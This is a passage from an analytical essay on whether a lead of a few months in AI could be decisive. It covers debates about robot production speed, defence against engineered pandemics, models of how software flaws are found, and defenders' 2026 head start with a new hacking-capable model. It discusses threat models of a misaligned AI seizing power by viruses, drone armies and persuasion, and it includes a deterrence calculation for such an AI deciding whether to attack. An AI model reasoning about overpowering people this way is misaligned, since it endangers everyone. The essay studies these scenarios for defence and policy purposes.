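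Kokotajlo and Buterin may also have had different countermeasures in mind. Kokotajlo accepted that defences like Buterin's could prevent a first strike from deciding the war, but not that they would win it. By that point in the scenario, the misaligned AI has a huge army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories. France could protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to that army. A countermeasure that can defeat an army takes much longer to field than one that keeps people alive through the first week.

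Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario and might look more like a war than a single strike. In the model, that means a longer *u*, which gives the defenders more time.

### How fast the leader can build

The two continued the argument that August, and it became clearer that they disagreed mainly about *a*. Davidson had written a post, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025), about winning through economic growth instead of war. In one example, a company has a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI. It has bought $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, and it wants to own more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion before a rival catches up in nine months.

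The company's capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine years, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. If its capital doubled every three months, it would still need more than two years.

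Davidson thought monthly doubling was unlikely so soon, but in a later note he found it more plausible, because the company might have AI far better than human level by the time it started building.

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson and another commenter both accepted that a six-month lead could mean an enormous gap in ability. Davidson thought that if AI improved itself as fast as in *AI 2027*, the leader's advantage might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he expected this burst of software progress to run out eventually. The followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and might have time to catch up if the factories still took years to build.

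Kokotajlo expected the factories to come much sooner, while the AI was still improving. As an example, he imagined Israel getting superintelligence six months before the United States. By the time the Americans were converting their first factories to make robots, Israel would already be producing large numbers of advanced robots and weapons. The example assumes that nobody attacks Israel or cuts off its trade in the meantime.

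Kokotajlo also thought there was a 5 to 50 percent chance that superintelligent AI could, in less than three months, design and build something like nanobots, microscopic machines that could replace much of ordinary industry. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent. He doubted that physical capital would double in under three months so soon after the software breakthrough, but said it was hard to know.

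The two views were therefore closer than "too big" and "fine" suggest. If building the machines for a takeover takes years, a six-month lag is probably manageable, provided the defence is quicker to build. If building them takes a few months, a six-month lag is almost certainly too long. Nobody has built anything with superintelligent AI, so the evidence on *a* comes from what people have managed so far and from calculations of what robots could add.

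### How long armed forces take

A state that wants a new weapon usually has to get it through its own military bureaucracy. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the largest American weapon programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that they now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and that the average will probably rise. According to another GAO publication, that is the time to an initial capability, so a full force takes longer.

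The Pentagon also has a faster route, meant to take five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with technology that wasn't ready, and some of the programmes GAO reviewed are ending without anything troops can use. AI might help to mature the technology sooner. It would help less when officials are too optimistic about the schedule and start a programme before its technology works.

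Armed forces can also be slow to absorb AI itself, although they don't have to build a factory for it. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued in 2026 that an American lead of three to six months over China is "effectively meaningless" militarily, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and a system that people trust in operations. These programmes need clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may decide what, and connections to old equipment.

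The conclusion doesn't quite follow from slowness alone. If both sides take 12 years, *a* and *d* cancel out, and the leader needs a lead only as long as *u*. A country that starts three months ahead would finish three months ahead and have the weapon to itself for that time. However, two bureaucracies are very unlikely to take equally long. If the defenders were only 10 percent faster over 12 years, they would gain more than 14 months, two or three times the usual lag in AI. A lead of a few months means little here because differences like this can easily outweigh it.

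Estes similarly said that a three-month gap could disappear quickly if the other side was better at putting AI to use. The Modern War Institute essay reports that the Pentagon now wants to integrate commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. If the Pentagon managed this while a rival took six months, the difference would be equivalent to a five-month lead in AI.

Thirty days will be hard for anything that has to work in combat. Many of the best models run only in large data centres, and an enemy would try to cut the connection to them. Ships, aircraft and forward bases need models that run on local computers, which are much smaller, so engineers have to adapt each new model to that hardware. The army has trained officers to do such work, but they have been less likely than other officers to be promoted, which gives them a reason to leave.

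Peacetime averages are a poor guide to how fast a frightened state could build weapons. The war in Ukraine raised production of small attack drones to more than two million a year, and that production began in workshops rather than purpose-built factories. A company or a misaligned AI wouldn't have to follow procurement rules, but it would still have to build its weapons.

### How long factories and robots take

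*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly the world could make robots if demand suddenly became almost unlimited. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai factory, one of the fastest built, produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Converting an existing car factory in the United States takes six to ten months.

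These times alone are about as long as the lag of open-weight models, so building even one new factory could use up most of the leader's head start.

The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that three years after a surge in demand, factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year and could plausibly make 5 to 10 million. The main shortage would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Today's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

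On the lower path, the world would have made very roughly two million humanoids after three years, about as many as China has soldiers. One country would have made fewer, so the two years in the invented robot example are quick by comparison. The example also assumes that the defenders would notice, which seems safe. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories as large as Tesla's in Texas, and a leader that bought most of the world's reducers would attract attention before it had built anything.

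A force of drones would be much quicker to build. The world already makes about 16 million a year, most of them without the parts that limit humanoid production, and 100 to 200 million a year seems achievable after three years. The defenders could expand their own drone production just as easily, so *a* and *d* would both be short.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage all this, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Estimates that go further vary widely. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up*, calculated that converted car factories might produce a billion robots a year in under five years. In a comment there, Kokotajlo guessed that superintelligent AI could reach that rate within about one year. A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thought it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million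 to a billion robots.

Kokotajlo's guess started from production in the Second World War. He thought people alone might increase robot production tenfold each year, as they had at first with combat aircraft, and that superintelligence would be significantly faster. Denain and Rivière collected wartime figures that are lower. After mobilisation, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, and even synthetic rubber production, which started from almost nothing, grew less than fivefold a year.

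A billion of today's humanoids would also need about 2,000 times the world's current annual output of planetary reducers, one of the scarce types. A superintelligent AI might design robots that don't need them, but manufacturers would still have to make enough of whatever replaced them for a billion robots. A year therefore seems too short to build a billion robots, though a leader might need far fewer to win.

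Robots could still make construction much faster in the long run by removing the shortage of workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used American data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Such an economy could double its output about once a year using 2017 production methods, with robots in place of people.

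Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and too few of the machines that make other machines, so it couldn't grow at full speed immediately. In Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but energy, which everything else needs, takes about four years to double for the first time. Running all equipment day and night would cut this to 2.4 years, but allowing a realistic four to six months to build each new plant brings it back to about four. The second doubling is much faster.

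The calculation leaves out new technology, so superintelligent AI could shorten these times. It also assumes that everyone wants growth and that robots can replace workers everywhere from the start, which favors the leader.

Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and that military power still depends on industry. A six-month lead looks modest by the same arithmetic. Between two economies of equal size, it would give the leader about 40 percent more production once both were doubling every year, but only about 9 percent more during a first doubling that took four years.

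The leader may not control the new factories. Davidson expects that if American companies lead in AI, much of the production will happen abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI might tell workers in Germany how to build better robots with German machines. In a conflict, the German government could seize those robots much faster than it could build its own.

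A leader six months ahead would therefore have to win mainly with better weapons, not with more of them. Kokotajlo thinks it could, because its weapons might be decades more advanced. But unless the leader can make them with its existing machines, it has to build new production lines for each new design, and the defenders can also use the time this takes.

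## Can a slightly weaker AI defend against a stronger one?

A weaker AI can sometimes defend against a stronger one, because a defence doesn't have to be as clever as the attack. A good air filter can catch a brilliantly designed virus along with an ordinary one. But the stronger AI has the advantage if it can attack through a single weakness that only it can find, or if the defenders know what to build but never build it.

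Kokotajlo and Davidson's argument over a six-month lead was mainly about how much time the defenders would have. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes the technical case that defences could work at all. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI releases a dozen viruses in mid-2030. They spread without symptoms until a chemical spray makes them deadly, and drones then hunt down the survivors.

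Buterin finds it inconsistent that everyone else's defences barely improve in a scenario where medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029, because a world with such medicine ought to be good at stopping infections. Kokotajlo sees no contradiction, because nearly all the scenario's new technology comes from a few AI systems that end up working together. Buterin's argument therefore holds only if defenders have capable AI of their own.

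### Slowing a virus

Buterin would combine several defences against disease. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps would clean shared air, and sensors would detect infections within hours so that infected people could stay at home. New treatments would strengthen the immune system against infections in general. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, early detection by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce the number of people each infected person infects by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

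Whether that is enough depends on the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if the defences push this number below 1. The usual figure for measles, one of the most contagious diseases, is 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction brings that to between 0.67 and 1, so Buterin's calculation works for measles, but with no margin at the upper end. He gives the combined effect as 10- to 20-fold, and measles would still spread after a 10-fold reduction.

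The usual figure may be too high for most places. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* (Fu, Sbarra and colleagues, 2026) used 172 antibody surveys from 57 countries. Three quarters of its estimates were below 12, and only 12 percent were above 18. The highest was 147, which would still be about 8 after an 18-fold reduction, but the two highest estimates came from surveys done before vaccination began. The median for surveys from 2011 to 2019 was about 5, and even a sixfold reduction would stop measles at that level.

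Cutting the amount of virus in the air to a quarter is fairly easy in a single room. If fresh air already replaces the room's air twice an hour, the defenders need a device equivalent to six more air changes an hour. Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) report in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* that a typical portable cleaner is equivalent to ten in a room 15 feet square. Ultraviolet lamps near the ceilings of hospital rooms have achieved the equivalent of 24 against tuberculosis, which is harder to kill with ultraviolet light than many viruses.

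Doing this for a whole population is much harder. In a simulation that Lerner and colleagues cite, better filters in schools' existing air ducts cut the risk of catching measles by only 28 to 33 percent, a factor of about 1.5 at best. Ultraviolet lamps did better in one preschool. After it installed them in December 1945, absences for respiratory illness fell to between a third and a half of their earlier rate, except in the peak summer months, according to *Decreased Respiratory-Related Absenteeism among Preschool Students*. But *Estimating the nationwide transmission risk of measles in US schools* describes an outbreak in New York State in 1945 and 1946 in which 84 percent of unvaccinated pupils at a school with such lamps caught measles.

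Lerner and colleagues note that researchers have since blamed failures of this kind on places without lamps, such as school buses, where children kept infecting one another. A few such places can undo much of the benefit. Suppose that 80 percent of transmission happens where cleaner air cuts it to a quarter, and 20 percent happens elsewhere. Total transmission falls to 0.8 ÷ 4 + 0.2 = 0.4 of its former level, a reduction by a factor of 2.5 instead of 4. The three defences together then give a factor of about 11, so a disease with a reproduction number of 15 would still spread. Even if the lamps stopped all transmission where they were installed, they would give only a factor of 5.

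The factor of 3 for early warning is also uncertain. Ordinary PCR tests find only the genetic sequences they are designed to detect, so Buterin relies on newer methods that can read unknown ones. If these missed the new virus, the remaining defences would reduce transmission by a factor of 6, and a virus as contagious as measles would still infect two or three people per case. An engineered virus might also spread more easily than measles.

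A reproduction number below 1 wouldn't protect people whom the attacker infected directly. If each case infects two thirds of a person on average, every initial case leads to three cases in total (1 + ⅔ + 4⁄9 + …). The attacker would therefore have to expose roughly a third of humanity directly to infect most of it. The virus would still be a terrible weapon, but exposing that many people would take far more preparation than releasing it in a dozen cities, and the defenders would have more chances to notice.

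Air cleaning suits defenders with weaker AI because they can install it without knowing which virus is coming, and it works before anyone has detected an outbreak. A stronger AI could try to design around it, for instance with a virus that infects people at a very low dose, but using a new virus wouldn't be enough on its own to make the filters useless.

Buterin accepts that a biological war waged by AI would be extremely dangerous. He argues only that the quick and complete victory in *AI 2027* is unlikely. Even this holds only if authorities outside the attacker's control run local security, the attacker can't disable everyone's defences by hacking, and it can't persuade people that they don't need any.

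### Why software could become safe

Buterin expects defence to win in the end, though many security experts think software will always have flaws and that defenders can at best fix them quickly. He reasons that a developer can search a program for flaws before releasing it, so attackers have to find ones the developer missed. If good flaw-finding AI is widely available, developers can run it on every change they make. They can also have AI prove mathematically that a program will never do certain things, and divide systems into compartments so that a break-in to one doesn't open the others.

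He concedes that if only an attacker has a superhuman flaw-finder, the attacker will find many flaws in the short run. He also expects some flaws to survive because people won't work out exactly what they want a program to do, so the code will correctly follow the wrong instructions. Others will survive in unimportant software, because companies will prefer to use AI to write more code instead of safer code.

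Buterin thinks neither kind matters for the few systems that keep people alive. That seems too optimistic about the first kind. A hospital or a power grid needs rules about who may change what and who may override those rules in an emergency, and such rules are easy to get wrong.

He presents a chart of falling error rates in well-made software, but it is weak evidence because an AI research tool compiled the figures. He also argues that if the 100 million superintelligent copies in *AI 2027*, thinking 2,400 times as fast as people, couldn't produce secure code, they would hardly be as powerful as the scenario describes. This shows that secure code should be possible in such a world, but the copies that could write it belong to the attacker, and the defenders have only weaker AI.

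### A thousand flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of zero-days is:

flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws that the defender misses

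Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and the two sides always search equally well.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
| 30% | 210 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 70% | 210 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | about 10 |
| 100% | 0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect better flaw-finding tools to help attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides have found few of the flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so better searching gives the attacker more to use. Once each side has found more than half, the defender closes flaws faster than the attacker finds new ones. The number of flaws is finite, so once the defender has found them all, the attacker gains nothing from searching further. Good AI on both sides is therefore not enough for safety if it finds only half the flaws.

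Suppose the attacker has the better AI, and it finds 900 of 1,000 flaws while the defender's finds 800. If the searches are independent, the defender misses 20 percent of the flaws the attacker found, which leaves the attacker with 180. If the attacker found every flaw the defender did, only 100 are left. Those 100 are probably the hardest to find, so giving the defender's AI more time may not help.

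| Flaws the defender finds | Attacker keeps, independent searches | Attacker keeps, greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 180 | 100 |
| 900 | 90 | 0 |
| 990 | 9 | 0 |

The last row can describe a defender with slightly weaker AI that has searched for longer or seen the source code, or a later time when both AIs have improved. If the attacker by then found 99.5 percent of the flaws, it would still be ahead, but with independent searches it would keep only about 10 that the defender had missed, far fewer than before.

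However, if any one flaw gives the attacker control of the system, nine are as useful to the attacker as 180. A defender who missed only one flaw would still face a 90 percent chance that the attacker had found it. To protect such a system, the defender has to find every flaw or prove that whole classes of flaw cannot exist.

An attacker who has to get through several layers of protection needs a usable flaw in each one. If there are three separate layers and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding a flaw in each, the attack succeeds one time in eight. A single flaw may also give access to only one kind of machine. That could be enough for a theft, but a leader who wants to settle a war has to disable most of the weapons the enemy could retaliate with, and those may run on very different software.

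### Do both sides find the same flaws?

The defenders gain more from catching up when their AI finds the same flaws as the attacker's. Suppose their AI reaches 900 flaws five months after the attacker's does. Once the defenders have fixed those flaws, the attacker loses its last 100 usable ones if both AIs found the same flaws, but still has 90 if they searched independently.

When people searched for software flaws, attackers and defenders seem to have found few of the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2017 RAND study that supports this, though not conclusively. They also guess that highly optimised tools might overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would help defenders.

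This is now happening with Linux, the operating system on most servers. In April 2026, Linux maintainer greg k-h (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaws within the few days it took to fix them. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained of "enormous duplication" because people were finding "the same things with the same tools", as reported in Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*.

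The reports come from people using similar models, so they are good evidence that equally capable AIs overlap in the flaws they find. They are weak evidence of what a much better, unreleased model would find. It might find everything the public models do, plus another hundred flaws that nobody else reports.

Overlap also weakens the advantage defenders get from pooling their discoveries, which they can do because they all want the flaws fixed. Two defenders who each independently find 80 percent of the flaws together find 96 percent, leaving the attacker 36 of its 900. Three leave it about seven. But if they all use similar AI and find the same 800 flaws, the second and third add nothing. Defenders would do best with several AIs that search in different ways and together find everything the attacker's AI finds.

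### Fixing flaws and adding new ones

An attacker can still use a flaw that the defender has found but not fixed. In a contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, AI found 77 percent and fixed 61 percent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code, according to an October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). If a defender found and fixed the same shares of the 1,000 flaws, an attacker who had independently found 900 could use 351 of them. If the defender had fixed every flaw it found, the attacker could use 207.

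This count can understate the harm from delay, because more attackers may take up a flaw the longer it stays open. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this process mathematically and finds that the expected number of attacks stays finite only if the growth rate of attackers' activity is lower than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and the rate at which they fix them. Finding flaws faster therefore can't make up for fixing them too slowly, or the reverse. For example, if the number of attackers using a flaw doubles every week, the number of attacks keeps rising when defenders take two weeks to fix half the remaining machines, but falls when they take three days.

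Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that nobody adds flaws during the search, but real software changes constantly, and AI may add to the problem by writing much more code. The defender can still gain the advantage if it checks new code well enough. If developers write code with 100 new flaws a year, an AI that catches 99 percent of them before release lets one through, while an AI that catches 80 percent lets through 20, and the defender never finishes searching.

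### Attacks that don't run out

The limited number of flaws favours the defender late in the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a simple model of an invasion, where the border has a limited number of places to attack. The attacker needs twice the defender's force at a place to break through, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit there. With ten places and two units per side, the defender can post only 0.2 units at each place. The attacker sends one unit to each of two places, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through in total. With five units per side, the defender can post 0.5 units at each place, and nothing gets through.

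A defender can't close off the sky to missiles as it can close the last gap in a border, because its interceptors would get in one another's way. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, then on average two missiles get through in an attack of ten and 200 in an attack of a thousand. Firing two interceptors at each missile would cut the 200 to 40, but the number getting through would still grow with the size of the attack.

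If AI let both sides build ten times as many missiles, the attacker would gain. Drones may suit the defender better, because they can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is plausible but far from certain that enough drones could fill the air around a target.

### An adviser against a persuader

The leader's AI might persuade people to give up their defences instead of breaking through them. Buterin's answer is to give people AI of their own, so that the leader's AI would face a person helped by "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". The analyser would point out false claims and manipulation, and it would run on the user's own device so that the leader couldn't secretly alter it.

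The analyser could be useful even if it couldn't out-argue the persuader. It could look up a claim, notice when a message pressures the reader to decide immediately, or advise waiting for a second opinion. Simple versions already exist. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker scans messages on the user's phone, and similar tools check web links, rumours and cryptocurrency addresses.

Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools in time would be very hard. He thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs. He also wants people to get their information from many separate sources, so that no single persuader can reach everyone in the same way.

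This is the least certain of his three cases. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not analyse persuasion, and nobody knows whether the ways to mislead a person run out as software flaws do. A slightly weaker analyser might catch most manipulation but miss the kind that requires planning further ahead than it can, like the military traps Pruet and colleagues describe. The user also has to listen to it. The analyser is most useful for claims that someone can check, such as whether a factory is making weapons, and least useful against a long-term plan made up entirely of true statements and reasonable requests.

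### Attacks that nobody planned for

Abram Demski, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, objects more generally to Buterin's method of describing a defence against one weapon at a time. He argues that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better way to attack than any people can think of. Another commenter suggests that it might combine several attacks, such as a virus that passes through the most popular air filters, poison in the water, and drones for anyone who survives.

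The best reply is that some defences work against many different attacks. Clean air helps against viruses that nobody has imagined, and a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw holds however clever the attacker is. The defenders' AI would also look for new strategies, and the Linux reports suggest that similar AIs often have the same ideas.

But strategies are harder to count than flaws. A defender can know roughly how much of a program there is to check, but nobody can list all the ways to defeat a country. If the stronger AI has even one workable strategy that the weaker AI can't think of, that may be enough. The objection is therefore stronger when the capability gap is larger. Buterin partly agrees. He thinks defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, which is why he wants AI to spread widely.

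General protection can also be impractical. Buterin would rather make everyone harder to attack ("armor the sheep") than watch everyone for signs of an attack. Kokotajlo agrees when both are possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the only good strategy is to make sure the most powerful AI is trustworthy.

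### Defences that nobody builds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, objects in the same discussion that people don't usually build defences in advance, even when they could. He asks why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of the delusions some develop while talking to chatbots. He adds that even after Covid-19, governments didn't shut down the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in fast defences.

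The history of ultraviolet lamps supports his point. Hospitals and schools began using them against airborne disease almost a hundred years ago. Lerner and colleagues recount that people largely neglected the lamps after antibiotics and vaccines became available and some trials failed. A ceiling lamp costs $900 to $1,600, or about $300 a year including upkeep when bought in bulk, so money can't be the whole explanation. Owners also have to want the lamps, install them properly and maintain them through years in which nothing happens.

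The same is true of computer security. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the debate over attack and defence assumes defenders will respond to a growing threat, but many organisations don't. Only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Companies tend to spend much more on security after a successful attack. Waiting until then may have been sensible until recently, because there were too few skilled criminals to attack every company that neglected its security. AI removes that protection because it can do much of the criminals' work.

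Defenders may also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hospitals and other critical services struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check that the tools are reliable. By contrast, an attacker can use an unreliable tool and try again if it fails.

Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. He replies that AI could install them by 2030, which addresses labour and cost but not who would decide to install them. A few large software companies can protect many customers by fixing their own products, although customers who run old or home-made systems get little benefit. Cleaning indoor air requires a decision from the owner of almost every building, or a law that forces them to act.

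Some defences may also come too late because they need AI that arrives only when the danger does. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on the analysers. Nobody in the scenario could build them before 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. Lamps, filters and software updates avoid this problem because people can install them now.

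### Surviving is easier than winning

Kokotajlo, thinking of the robot army in *AI 2027*, objected that a defender can avoid annihilation and still lose the war. Buterin's condition that local authorities run their own security partly answers this, because other armed forces would remain. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, doubts that police forces could stand up to a national army. He suggests that governments might instead buy the AI for different military units from different companies, so that no single AI controls them all. But he also thinks those AIs might join forces, in which case this wouldn't help.

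Buterin argues that an AI already in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that its attack would at least partly fail might deter it. If the AI values complete victory at 100, its present position at 80 and a failed attack at 0, it should attack only when its chance of success is above 80 percent. Defences that cut that chance from 95 to 70 percent would then deter the attack, even though it would probably have succeeded.

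Deterrence is weaker against a leader that expects to lose its position. If rivals will catch up within months, and the leader thinks its position will then be worth only 30, a 70 percent chance of success looks attractive. A leader that expects to keep pulling ahead can instead wait until its army is large enough to make success almost certain. Partial defences therefore deter best when the leader is content with what it has and doesn't expect its chances to improve.

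## What did cyber defenders gain from a head start in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders at selected organisations first access to its new model, the best hacking AI at the time. Attackers had to wait about five to seven months for open-weight models to catch up. The defenders used the time to find thousands of serious flaws, but fixes often reached users slowly, and attacks using AI rose in the autumn.

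In 2026 the leader in AI was helping cyber defenders, so the year's events give some idea of how much a head start of a few months helps under favourable conditions. Most arguments about decisive technologies assume instead that the leader is the attacker.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this kind of interval an adaptation buffer. It is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare.

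Toner proposes using this time well instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of attackers' hands permanently. She thinks permanent control would fail because a given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

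Developers can make a buffer end later by keeping new models private for a while, and forecasters can make it start earlier, because preparation can begin as soon as people clearly see a capability coming. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, since OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to do this. An earlier forecast adds as much preparation time as a delay of the same length, provided somebody acts on it.

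Defenders could also use the newest AI against attackers who have only older AI. Toner expects this to work in some cases, but many of the preparations she suggests don't require AI, such as training the people who run power and water systems, planning how to recover from a large attack, and stockpiling protective equipment.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They compare it to preparing for a warmer climate, as opposed to cutting emissions. In their framework, society can interrupt an attack at three points. For an attack on a power grid, these would be:

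- Avoidance, which makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example through agreements between countries to prosecute hackers.
- Defence, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example through better security software.
- Remedy, which limits the damage from a successful attack, for example through spare capacity and plans for quick repairs.

Toner acknowledges that a buffer may not be long enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If several new threats arrived within a few years, during great economic and political upheaval, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances".

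### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it to a group of defenders through Project Glasswing. Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking. According to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said "This is not a special model" and predicted that other developers would have similar systems in a few months.

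The selected defenders had Anthropic's model, Mythos, to themselves for only nine weeks. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that on June 9 the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against misuse. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. That count may include time before the April announcement, when nobody outside the company had the model.

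Attackers who wanted a model without effective safeguards had to wait longer, though how much longer depends on which open-weight model counts as having caught up. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and released the weights two weeks later, a little less than five months after Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests.

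Others put GLM-5.3 slightly lower. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes it as close to Mythos Preview rather than equal. The security company Irregular ran it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, leaves less doubt because AISI found it level with Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.

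Two security experts had estimated this date. In April, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor gave defenders "something like six months", as quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In June, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, said 7 to 10 months. Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026) describes this figure both as the time remaining and as the current lag, so it is unclear whether the months run from Clinton's speech or from the announcement of Mythos Preview.

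| Forecast or event | Date | Months after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stamos's forecast | October 2026 | 6 |
| Clinton's forecast, counted from the announcement | November 2026 to February 2027 | 7 to 10 |
| Clinton's forecast, counted from the speech | January to April 2027 | 9½ to 12½ |
| GLM-5.3's weights | End of August 2026 | just under 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | November 2026 | about 7 |

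Stamos's prediction was right to within about a month, whichever model counts. Clinton's was right only on the most generous reading, counting from April and ignoring GLM-5.3. Clinton's range is close to the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025, but the lag had probably shortened since then. A company that planned for ten months would have expected to be safe until at least February, and attackers would have arrived three to five months before that.

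Z.ai also gave defenders a head start by letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in the two weeks before it released the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is long enough to help a browser maker that updates its product every week, but most other organisations install updates too slowly to benefit.

### What the defenders found and fixed

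Anthropic chose partners such as Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation because their fixes would protect many other people. It later added 150 more partners, according to mtslive's *Cybersecurity after Mythos*. OpenAI let a wider range of defenders apply for access to its security models.

Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. On April 21, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that a single scan of open-source software would probably yield about 3,900 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. In total, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws.

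Mozilla notes in *The zero-days are numbered* that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the Firefox flaws. The model made that expertise cheap, which Mozilla thinks favours defenders in the long run. An attacker can spend months of skilled work on a single flaw, while a defender has to check everything, which cheap expertise makes possible.

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Mozilla's success to both the model and the company's improved methods for directing AI models and filtering out false reports. A less experienced organisation would have had to spend part of its head start learning to do this.

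Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, published in the main international register. Their monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490. They published about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the old record.

These numbers measure discovery better than safety. Part of the increase may have come from more people looking for flaws, and a flaw in the register can remain unpatched on millions of machines. The count also leaves out flaws that defenders had found but not yet published, and there may be many of these. Glasswing's 10,000 flaws are more than twice the totals for June and July combined, although not all of them were in those 21 organisations' products.

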